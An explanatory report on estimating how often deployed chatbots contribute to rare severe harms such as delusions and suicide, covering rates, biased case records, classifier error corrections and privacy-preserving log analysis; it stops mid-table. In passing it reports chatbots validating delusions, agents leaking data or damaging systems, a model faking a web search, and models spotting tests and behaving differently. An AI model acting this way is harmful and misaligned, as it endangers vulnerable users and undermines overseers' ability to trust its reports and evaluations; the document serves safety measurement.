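# Measuring rare severe harms from deployed AI with biased and incomplete data

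## What counts as a rare severe harm and what a rate requires

Hundreds of millions of people now use AI systems, mostly chatbots, and a small number come to serious harm while using them. Some have developed delusions over months of conversation with a chatbot, and some have killed themselves. Measuring such harms means finding out how often they happen, to whom, and whether they are becoming more common. The field is young and borrows most of its methods from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, where researchers have long worked with scattered and incomplete records.

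A tail harm is a severe harm that affects a very small share of users or interactions. Even a very small share can mean many victims if a system is widely used. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly users of OpenAI's ChatGPT at about 850 million in December 2025. A harm that affected one in a million of those users each week would affect 850 people a week. Yet a safety team that read the conversations of 10,000 randomly chosen users every week would wait about two years, on average, to see its first case.

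### Signs, responses, outcomes and causes

Public discussion of these harms often confuses four things. The first is a sign of distress, such as a user writing something that suggests psychosis or an intention to die. The second is an inadequate response from the AI system, such as a reply that agrees with the user's delusion. The third is a harmful outcome in the person's life, such as a hospital stay, a lost job or a death. The fourth is attributable harm, the part of the observed harm that would not have happened without the AI system.

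Any of these can occur without the next. A novelist may write sentences that look like suicidal intent. A distressed user may ignore a poor reply, or die despite an excellent one. Someone who falls ill after a month of bad replies might have fallen ill anyway.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of users show signs of distress. It separately estimates that an update cut the rate of inadequate replies by 65% to 80%, but neither figure measures how many people were harmed.

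Others have been less careful about inferring cause from outcome. Danish researchers searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse. In *New research*, Aarhus University's press release on the study, they stress that they have not shown a direct causal link. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes an AI-generated entry on the same study. That entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), presents the suspected cause as established, stating that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides".

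### Numerators, denominators and units

A rate is the number of cases counted (the numerator) divided by the population or volume of use they came from (the denominator). Twelve deaths among a thousand users is a very different finding from twelve among 850 million, but a list of twelve news stories is consistent with either.

The two kinds of rate that matter most here are prevalence and incidence. Prevalence is the share of a defined population that has a condition at a point in time or during a stated period. Incidence is the number of new cases in a population per unit of time. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, the difference is in the numerator, which for prevalence includes everyone who is ill, no matter when they fell ill, and for incidence includes only those who have just fallen ill.

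The analyst must also choose a unit of analysis, meaning what to count. The rate depends heavily on this choice, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people each use a chatbot every week for four weeks, holding 20,000 conversations and sending 200,000 messages in total. Three of them write things that suggest delusional thinking. Person A was ill before the four weeks began and shows signs every week. Person B falls ill in the third week and shows signs in that week and the next. Person C shows signs on one night in the second week. Altogether, 20 conversations and 80 messages contain such signs. During the four weeks, 25 of the 1,000 people visit a psychiatric clinic, including A and B.

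| Unit of analysis | Units with signs | All units | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message | 80 | 200,000 | 0.04% |
| Conversation | 20 | 20,000 | 0.1% |
| User-week (one person's use in one week) | 7 | 4,000 | 0.175% |
| User, over the four weeks | 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Clinic patient | 2 | 25 | 8% |

Every row is correct, and the bottom figure is 200 times the top one. OpenAI's estimates differ in the same way. It estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

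The 0.3% in the table is a prevalence. The incidence excludes A from both the numerator and the denominator, because A was already ill and so could not newly fall ill. That leaves 2 new cases among 999 people, or about 0.2% in four weeks. Prevalence also depends on how long a condition lasts. If A stays ill all year, A will appear in 52 weekly counts and C in one, so multiplying a weekly share by 52 does not give the number of people affected in a year.

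Mistakes about units are easy to make. In a survey covered by PsyPost's *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap*, 15% of psychologists said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions related to their use of chatbots. That is a share of psychologists, not of patients. If every psychologist surveyed saw 50 patients, and each of the 15% had one such patient, the share of patients would be 0.3%.

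Mengesha and colleagues propose a template that guards against this. A well-formed question specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. For example, among adults who use a general-purpose chatbot every week, how many are admitted to hospital with a first psychotic episode each year? Nobody can currently answer that. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) points out that no nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes.

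### One case and the records it leaves

Person B's case illustrates where the available numbers come from instead. He has been talking to the chatbot about physics, mostly at night, and in the third week he becomes convinced that he and the chatbot have discovered a hidden law of nature. So far the only record is the provider's log. In the fourth week his sister takes him to the clinic, where a psychiatrist diagnoses a psychotic episode. The chatbot appears in the medical notes only if someone mentions it and the psychiatrist thinks it worth writing down. Some months later his sister gives his chat history to researchers and talks to a journalist, whose article leads to an entry in an incident database. Finally the family sues, and a court orders the provider to hand over its records.

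Most cases do not get that far. Suppose 1,000 people went through an illness like B's in the same year. Perhaps 400 of them saw a doctor, the notes mentioned a chatbot in 40 cases, newspapers covered four, and one family sued. (These numbers are also invented, and real cases can skip steps: a family may sue without any clinic visit, and the lawsuit may be what brings the journalist.)

Ascertainment is the process by which a case comes to be noticed and recorded, and epidemiologists have studied its failures for decades. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) describes disease surveillance as a pyramid in which each level captures only a fraction of the cases in the level below. The paper uses "under-ascertainment" for people who never seek care, who make up 600 of the 1,000 in the invented case. It uses "underreporting"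 for people who seek care but whose illness never reaches the surveillance system, which corresponds to the 360 whose notes omit the chatbot. In the paper's example, 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms see a doctor and the system records 55% of those visits, so each recorded case stands for about 3.4 infections.

For B's illness, the corresponding factor at the level of medical notes would be 25, and multiplying the 40 recorded cases by it would give the 1,000. Food poisoning researchers can estimate such factors because they have surveyed whole communities for stomach illness. No one has done an equivalent survey of chatbot harms yet, so the factor for them is unknown.

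Missing cases would matter less if the recorded ones were typical. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 people died, and that three of the four newspaper cases were deaths. The true share of deaths is 2%, but someone relying on the newspapers would estimate 75%, and collecting a hundred times as many stories chosen in the same way would not correct the estimate. This is selection bias, which is error caused by systematic differences between the recorded cases or people and those of interest. Catalog of Bias' *Ascertainment bias* describes a closely related distortion, in which the way researchers collect data makes some members of the target population more likely to be included than others.

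*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, found that reporting favours acute events that fit a lawsuit or a news story over harms that are private or build up slowly. For example, a teenager's death fits either one much better than a year of growing isolation does.

Ascertainment also changes over time, which can look like a trend in the harm itself. The Danish researchers saw a clear rise in notes that mention harmful chatbot use, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the group, attributes part of it to clinicians' greater awareness of the technology. Gibbons and colleagues describe the same effect for infections, where heavy media coverage can send more people to the doctor. A rising count may therefore reflect more reporting, more use of the product or more harm per use, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that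 nobody can interpret it without separating the three. They add that a constant bias largely cancels out when one compares two periods, so a poor source can sometimes reveal the direction of change even when its absolute numbers are worthless. But with chatbots so often in the news, it is hard to assume that the bias is constant.

Five kinds of source supply most of the evidence, and each draws its cases from a different point in B's story.

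- Provider logs hold production traffic, meaning real conversations between users and a deployed model, and so capture signs and responses but seldom outcomes.
- Donated transcripts are chat logs that users or relatives give to researchers voluntarily, like those of the 19 people whom Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, recruited through a survey, a support group and journalists.
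- Clinical records contain diagnoses, but they connect an illness to a chatbot only where a clinician wrote the connection down.
- Incident databases mostly gather news stories, and one entry can stand for a single death or, like the OECD's entry on the Danish study, for dozens of patients.
- Court disclosure can open a company's records on a single case, as when a US federal judge ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in Canada that killed eight people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

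Provider logs cover all of a product's active users, but nobody else. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying the effects of smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone. A user's activity also stops when they enter hospital or die, just as it does when they get bored, so the stop alone doesn't show whether they were harmed.

### Why tests before release cannot supply the rates

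Companies test their models before release, but those tests don't measure how often harm occurs in deployment, because testers deliberately choose hard prompts. OpenAI warns that its test conversations are "adversarially selected" to provoke bad replies and that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

Ignoring that warning can badly distort an estimate. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2025 chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with US users. They took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's results for "challenging" conversations, which in effect assumes that ordinary conversations about suicide get bad replies as often as hand-picked difficult ones. Their estimate is therefore probably too high, at least for ChatGPT. They found only three separate cases of suicide, murder-suicide or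 self-harm in the OECD's monitor for the same year. Those cases are outcomes, while the estimate counts conversations with bad replies, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure underreporting.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes two further weaknesses of conventional tests: they cover too few of the ways people use a model, and models can often recognise them and may then behave differently. When the researchers asked a model to tell test transcripts from real ones, it identified at least 98.9% of the tests and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests.

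Their remedy is to take the openings of real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the failures. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates that OpenAI later measured in use. The worst forecast for one model, GPT-5.4, was off by a factor of 21. It was for a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For the rarest harms, the obstacle is sample size. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Even a perfect forecast would cover only single replies, while the transcripts that Moore and colleagues collected often run to thousands of messages. No test before release can observe what happens to the person afterwards.

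### Other tail harms

Mental health harms are the best-measured case, since a provider has published estimates from its traffic, a hospital group has searched its notes and researchers have obtained transcripts. The same logic applies to serious misuse, such as cyberattacks and fraud, but the data are worse. Attackers conceal themselves and failed attacks go unreported, so both the numerator and the denominator are uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to establish even the direction of change in either case.

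It also applies to damaging actions by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending requests over a network. Williams and colleagues give leaks of sensitive information and harmful changes to live systems as examples. The unit of analysis matters greatly because one task can involve hundreds of actions. An agent that did something destructive once in 10,000 actions would do so in about 2% of tasks that took 200 actions each. Some types of damage are also easier to detect than others, since an owner soon notices deleted files but may never learn of leaked ones.

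## Counting rare events with classifiers that make mistakes

No provider can read all its users' conversations, so providers rely on classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "possible signs of psychosis" and "no such signs". Many classifiers are language models, and all of them make mistakes. When the thing they look for is rare, even a tiny error rate can produce more false alarms than real cases, so the share of users a classifier flags may be far from the share who show the signs.

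### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI's most recent rates come from its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. These rates describe the models' replies, not the state of the users. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's classifiers would mark about 0.056% of the model's turns as potential violations of its harassment policy. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published a month earlier, implies that 27 in a million replies would break the mental health policy, 27 the self-harm policy and 96 the policy on emotional reliance. The corresponding estimates for the older GPT-5.2 were 54, 36 and 162.

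Both cards use Williams and colleagues' method of replaying real conversations with a new model. The method is fairly good at predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for forecasts based on difficult prompts. Its estimates of the rates themselves are less reliable. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its biases are sometimes significant, because replayed conversations with GPT-5.4 gave different rates from real ones.

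Later cards show how hard it is to confirm such rates in live use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) reports that the new model's score in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 0.967 to 0.901, yet live experiments showed no increase in bad replies. The live result is weak reassurance because, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledged, such experiments have "wide error bars", since they are fairly small and bad replies are very rare. Suppose an experiment covered a million replies from each model, and the old model produced 27 bad ones. A model that was 30% worse would produce about 35, a difference that chance could easily create or hide. The simulated scores cannot establish the live rate either, because they come from deliberately hard cases, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again cautions.

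For the number of users who show signs of distress, the main source is the set of estimates that OpenAI published in October 2025.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The user figure counts only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the user shares together would count those users more than once.

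Futurism's *By the Numbers* repeats a calculation that 0.07% of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT then had would be about 560,000 people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts the user base at more than 900 million by February 2026. If the share had stayed the same, that would be at least 630,000 people a week, some of whom would have been ill with or without a chatbot.

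OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so uncommon, "even small differences in how we measure them" could significantly change the reported numbers. In a footnote, it explains that part of the reason is that it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall (or sensitivity), the share of real cases that the system flags. False positives lower precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real cases. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

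The clinicians OpenAI consulted also disagreed with each other, reaching the same verdict on the same replies only 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, since two clinicians who each rejected 30% of replies at random would agree 58% of the time. These clinicians were judging whether the model's replies were acceptable. The 0.07% depends on a different judgement, whether a user showed signs of psychosis, and OpenAI's post gives no agreement figure for that.

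### Why most flags can be false

If 0.07% of a million weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, there are 700 real cases. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% (both figures are invented) would flag 630 of them. It would also flag 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, adding 999 false alarms. In total it would flag 1,629 people, or about 0.16% of users, and only 39% of the people flagged would be real cases.

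The general formula for precision is:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The second term in the denominator is the false alarms. When prevalence is low, this term barely depends on it, so it stays about the same size as the number of real cases shrinks. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, deals with this problem. They point out that missed cases can remove only a limited share of the count, whereas false alarms can outnumber real cases many times over. The flagged total in the example above is 1,629. Lowering sensitivity from 90% to 50% would reduce it to 1,349, while lowering specificity from 99.9% to 99.5% instead would raise it to 5,627.

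Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses how high the score must be to trigger a flag. Three invented settings of the same classifier, applied to the same million users, show how much this choice affects the results.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Users flagged | Share of all users | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 60% | 99.99% | 520 | 0.05% | 81% |
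| Medium | 90% | 99.9% | 1,629 | 0.16% | 39% |
| Loose | 98% | 99% | 10,679 | 1.07% | 6% |

The true number is 700 in every row. None of the settings is wrong in itself, and a team that wants to offer help to everyone at risk might choose the loose setting, but it could not then report 1.07% as the prevalence.

Precision also determines how much work human reviewers face. At the medium setting, with 900 million weekly users, the classifier would flag about 1.5 million people a week. If each reviewer could assess 500 people a week, OpenAI would need about 2,900 reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

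A second classifier can do some of this work. Anthropic, for example, combines a screening classifier with one that grades severity. The second classifier runs only on what the first one flagged, and because 39% of those users are real cases, false alarms are much less of a problem. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, precision would rise to 99.8% and sensitivity would fall to 81%. But real classifiers' errors aren't independent, and both would probably flag a convincing suicide note written for a novel.

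### Working back from flags to cases

An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the flagged share. The flagged share is the sum of the real cases that the classifier found and its false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Here p is the true prevalence. Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

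p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models used as judges. The analyst estimates both error rates from a hand-labelled sample, called a calibration set. For the million users above, the calculation is (0.001629 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), which recovers the true rate of 0.07%.

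Now suppose the analyst believes the specificity is 99.95% when it is 99.9%. The numerator becomes 0.001129 and the estimate rises to 0.126%, nearly double the true rate. Among 900 million users, the analyst would estimate that about 1.13 million people are affected instead of 630,000, after underestimating false alarms by only one per 2,000 unaffected users.

An error in the other direction can make the estimated prevalence negative, as it would be if the analyst believed the specificity was 99.8%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used GPT-5.4 to sort pairs of items into similar and not similar, and set negative estimates to zero. The classifier got 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs right, so its specificity was about 96.8%, and any flagged share below 3.2% would give a corrected estimate of zero. That specificity is good enough for measuring something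 common, but it would be useless for a condition that affects 0.07% of users, especially since three errors in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%.

Low sensitivity can also make the correction unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this happens when the sum of sensitivity and specificity is close to 1, because the formula then divides by a very small number. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, an AI judge found only about 20% of faults. A reported fault rate of 10% would then imply a true rate of 29% to 56%. The paper calls this range illustrative because it measured the judge's sensitivity per type of fault but the fault rate per turn of conversation.

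OpenAI's post doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of its classifiers, or state whether its shares are raw or corrected. If the 0.07% is a raw flagged share, the specificity must be at least about 99.93%, or false alarms alone would exceed that share. Even then, the true share could be 0.02% (with 90% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity) or 0.14% (with 50% sensitivity and no false alarms).

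False alarms also distort trends. They add a roughly fixed amount to the count, which does not cancel out when two periods are compared, as a constant share of missed cases would. If the true prevalence in the example halved, the flagged share would fall from 0.163% to 0.131%, a drop of only 19%. An update that improved specificity from 99.9% to 99.95% would cut the flagged share by 31%, even if nothing about the users changed. Dobi and colleagues therefore check sudden rises before accepting them as real. They have the classifier label the same items again and send those with the most influence on the estimate to experts.

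### How much labelling it takes

The estimates depend on labelled examples, so an analyst has to decide how many to collect. Suppose experts read the conversations of 10,000 randomly chosen users and find seven cases, an observed rate p of 0.07%. The usual 95% confidence interval, which aims to contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of users sampled. This gives a range from 0.018% to 0.122%. The formula works badly for small counts. With two cases, the lower end would be below zero. Exact intervals, calculated from the binomial distribution, avoid this and give 0.028% to 0.144% for seven cases and 0.002% to 0.072% for two.

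Statistical precision depends on the number of cases found. About 100 cases give a margin of error of 20%, and about 400 give 10%. At a prevalence of 0.07%, finding 400 cases by random sampling would require labelling about 570,000 users.

If the experts find no cases in a random sample of n people, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n for the true prevalence, with 95% confidence. This is because, if the true prevalence is p, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − p) to the power of n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding no cases among 10,000 randomly sampled users is therefore compatible with a prevalence as high as 0.03%, which would be 270,000 people among 900 million.

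The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every case in the sample. If a classifier with 20% sensitivity reviewed the sample, the upper limit would be five times higher, and if its sensitivity were unknown, there would be no upper limit. *Catching One in Five* describes a batch in which the AI judge flagged nothing. The Rogan-Gladen correction then has no signal to correct, and the paper concludes that only independent human labels can bound the true rate.

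The same arithmetic gives the number of labelled negatives needed to tell whether a classifier's specificity is 99.9% or 99.95%. Labelled negatives are users whom experts have confirmed to be non-cases, and the analyst counts how many of them the classifier flags. Among 15,000 negatives, the expected number of false alarms is 15 if specificity is 99.9% and 7.5 on average if it is 99.95%. The margin of error around 15 is about 7.6, so the interval reaches down to about 7.4 and still just includes 7.5. It takes about 15,400 negatives before the interval around the expected count excludes the lower number. Even then, the count would come out lower than expected about half the time, and the interval would include both possibilities. With 30,000 negatives, the chance of ruling out 99.95% when the true specificity is 99.9% is about five in six. Dobi and colleagues also base the size of their validation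 samples on the number of negatives.

Expert labels also contain errors. A random sample of 15,000 users would contain about ten real cases, of which the classifier would flag nine. If the experts failed to recognise half of the ten, four or five correct flags would look like false alarms. The measured specificity would drop from 99.9% to about 99.87%, and the corrected prevalence would fall by roughly half. The correction can only estimate the prevalence of what the experts would label as cases. A majority vote among several reviewers helps somewhat. Dobi and colleagues found that the majority verdict of three human reviewers scored about three points higher than a single reviewer's verdict on a combined measure of precision and recall.

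### Choosing what to label

Random sampling is simple and unbiased, but it uses almost all of the experts' time on people who show no signs of the harm. Enriched sampling picks likely cases more often and then corrects for this. In a two-stage version, a low-compute classifier first scores every user. Experts then label some users from each score group, and each labelled user is weighted by how many users in that group he or she represents.

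Among the same million users, the 1,629 whom the classifier flagged form the high-score group. Suppose that 60 of the 70 cases it missed are in a middle group of 20,000 users who scored just below the threshold, and the other ten are among the remaining 978,371.

| Score group | Users | Labelled | Cases found | Weight | Estimated cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 1,629 | 500 | 193 | 3.3 | 629 |
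| Middle | 20,000 | 2,000 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Low | 978,371 | 20,000 | 0 | 48.9 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 22,500 | 199 | | 689 |

The estimate of 689 is close to the true 700. Dividing 199 by 22,500 would give a prevalence of 0.88%, more than twelve times too high, because cases are deliberately overrepresented in the sample.

The margin of error for the high and middle groups together is about 74 cases either way. A random sample of 22,500 users would contain about 16 cases and have a margin of about 346. The experts found no cases in the 20,000 chat histories they read from the low group, but by the rule of three that group could still contain up to 147, and finding a single case would have added 49 to the estimate. Skipping the low group would save that reading, but a team that labels only flagged users can measure only its classifier's precision, not its sensitivity, so it can't tell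 how many cases it is missing.

Pinterest has used a more elaborate version of this design every day for over a year. It samples content with probability proportional to views multiplied by a risk score, has a language model label the sampled items, and weights each item by the inverse of its selection probability. In the three policy areas that Dobi and colleagues report, the share of violating items in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as when sampling by views alone. The risk score only determines which items are labeled, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In a simulation, a badly degraded score widened the confidence interval by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value.

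Too much enrichment can make the estimate less precise. When the researchers made the simulated sampling depend very heavily on the risk score, 20% of the sample were violations, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with moderate enrichment. This was because the sample included a few violations with low scores, each of which had a very large weight.

Weights also matter when measuring a classifier's error rates, because it might do well on textbook descriptions of psychosis and badly on the ambiguous, joking or half-translated messages found in real traffic. Error rates measured on a convenient set of examples would then give the wrong correction. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by having experts review a random part of the same weighted sample used for the estimate.

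PPI++, a method described in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It starts from the share of cases that people found in the labelled sample, then adjusts that share up if the classifier flags a larger proportion of the full traffic than of the sample, and down if it flags a smaller one. The Rogan-Gladen correction has the advantage that an analyst can in principle reuse the error rates when a new chatbot model comes out, but only if the classifier makes the same mistakes on conversations with the new model as it did with the old one.

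### From messages to users and from weeks to years

A classifier's error rate for one unit of analysis does not carry over to another. Suppose a provider classifies single messages with a specificity of 99.99% and flags every user who has at least one flagged message. If the errors are independent, an unaffected user who sends 100 messages in a week has about a 1% chance of a false flag, and one who sends 1,000 has about a 10% chance. Both are far above 0.07%. Heavy users would appear more disturbed than light users even if there were no difference between them, which makes it harder to tell whether heavy use is harmful.

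Classifying messages one at a time can also miss real cases. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a message may look harmless without what the user wrote earlier, sometimes in a different conversation. OpenAI gives ChatGPT short "safety summaries" of relevant earlier conversations to help it respond to such cases. A classifier used for counting needs similar context to detect users whose warning signs build up gradually.

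Converting a weekly rate into a yearly one is harder still. If the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania in every week of the year, OpenAI's 0.07% a week would also be 0.07% a year. If they were different people every week, the yearly share would be 52 times as high, or about 3.6%. For a stable population of 900 million users, the two extremes are 630,000 people and about 33 million. (A real user base changes during the year as people join and leave, which makes the yearly denominator larger than the weekly one.)

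The share of users affected in a year is 3.64% divided by the average number of weeks in which an affected user shows signs. An average of four weeks would mean 0.9% of users a year, and 13 weeks would mean 0.28%. A psychotic episode can last for months, which suggests a figure well below 3.6%, but someone who is ill for months may use the chatbot in only some of those weeks.

A provider could learn more by following accounts over the year and counting each flagged user once. But false alarms accumulate faster than real cases when the real cases persist. With a weekly specificity of 99.9%, and again assuming independent errors, an unaffected user has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag in 52 weeks. Among a million users, about 50,000 would be falsely flagged. If the real cases were the same 700 people all year, only about 1% of the users flagged during the year would be real cases,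 compared with 39% in any single week. Requiring flags in several different weeks would remove most of the false alarms, but it would also remove people like Person C, who showed signs on only one night.

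## Provider logs analysed through privacy-preserving clustering

Correcting a classifier's count requires labelled examples, and someone usually has to read private conversations to label them. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, so providers have good reason to limit who can read these conversations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a tool that leaves most of the reading to AI models and shows analysts only descriptions of large groups of conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version of the tool, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights.

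### How Clio works

The analyst starts with a sample of conversations, usually chosen at random. A language model extracts several "facets" from each conversation, such as its language, its length and what the user wanted. The model describes what the user wanted in a short summary, and is instructed to leave out private details. For Person B, who believed he had found a hidden law of nature, the summary might be "the user wants help developing a theory of physics".

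Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k clusters. The analyst chooses k, which can be in the thousands for a large dataset. The algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

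Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. For each remaining cluster, a model writes a title and a description from a sample of the summaries, again omitting private details. Finally, a model audits the descriptions and removes clusters that still reveal private information. Analysts can browse the results as a map or as a hierarchy that runs from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

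In a test on 5,000 conversations, private information appeared in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The judge was a language model that gave the right answer on 98% of 1,237 examples with known answers. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) later tested a local copy of Clio and concluded that its layered protections were insufficient.

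### Accuracy and the search for classifier errors

Tamkin and colleagues checked each step by hand. Of 200 summaries, 96% were accurate. Most of the faulty ones came from long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests. This weakness is worrying when measuring mental health harms, because delusional conversations tend to be long. Reviewers also found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

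The researchers then tested the process on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. Clio sorted 94% of them into the correct category out of 20. On a second set, about harmful topics, it sorted 84% correctly. The researchers believe the lower score was partly because the model that wrote the test conversations tended to avoid such topics. The average category in both sets held about a thousand conversations, so neither test showed whether Clio would find a topic with only ten conversations.

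Clio can also expose mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. A model scored randomly sampled conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. Clusters with many flags but low scores pointed to false positives, which included requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. Clusters with high scores but few flags pointed to false negatives. For example, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

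A team counting signs of psychosis could use the same comparison to find, for example, that fantasy games cause many of its false alarms. But it could not measure sensitivity or specificity this way, because the method treats the model's score as the truth. Human and model scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 on the 200 hand-checked conversations, which shows that they ranked the conversations similarly but doesn't establish that they used the same cutoff. And if the scoring model and the safety classifier both missed the same delusion, the comparison would not reveal it.

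### Why rare harms disappear

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". The most obvious reason is the minimum cluster size, for which Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would appear about ten times in a sample of a million. With that minimum, Clio would discard those ten conversations even if it clustered them perfectly. It would also discard a cluster of sixty conversations by Person B, because they all come from one account.

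A sample of 5 million would contain about 50 cases and, at the 2024 price, cost only about $2,400 to process. But the larger sample helps only if the 50 cases end up in the same cluster. K-means is designed to minimise the sum of the squared distances between the embeddings and their cluster centres. Fifty unusual conversations contribute very little to that sum, so using a centre to split a huge group of coding questions often reduces it more than giving the unusual conversations their own centre. Because k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, the unusual ones then join whichever large clusters are nearest.

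The summaries make this worse. A summary such as "help developing a theory of physics" would probably put Person B's conversation in a cluster with a title like "explain concepts in physics", alongside those of students and hobbyists. An analyst who already suspected a problem could define a different facet, such as whether the AI endorsed an implausible claim, but one of Clio's main purposes was to find problems that nobody had anticipated.

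Anthropic's safety team runs the analysis without the minimum cluster sizes or the final audit, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The privacy rules therefore explain why rare harms are missing from the published results, but clustering can still hide such harms in the internal results.

### What differential privacy does to small counts

Clio's protections depend on language models following their instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, propose a version with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. It requires that, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible outputs E,

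Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

where M is the analysis. If ε and δ are small, the published results would have been almost as likely without any particular conversation, so they reveal little about it.

Urania protects privacy by adding random noise when it places cluster centres, counts the conversations in each cluster and counts keywords. It skips clusters whose noisy count falls below a cut-off. For the rest, a model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania then writes each cluster's description using only the most common keywords, so descriptions can't mention delusions if no word on the list relates to them. Noise can also lift an empty cluster above the cut-off, in which case Urania gives it random keywords.

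The noise has the same typical size whether the count is large or small. Liu and colleagues used ε = 1 for cluster sizes. The ranges below, calculated from their noise formula, would contain the published count at least 95% of the time.

| True count | Published count, ε = 1 | Published count, ε = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
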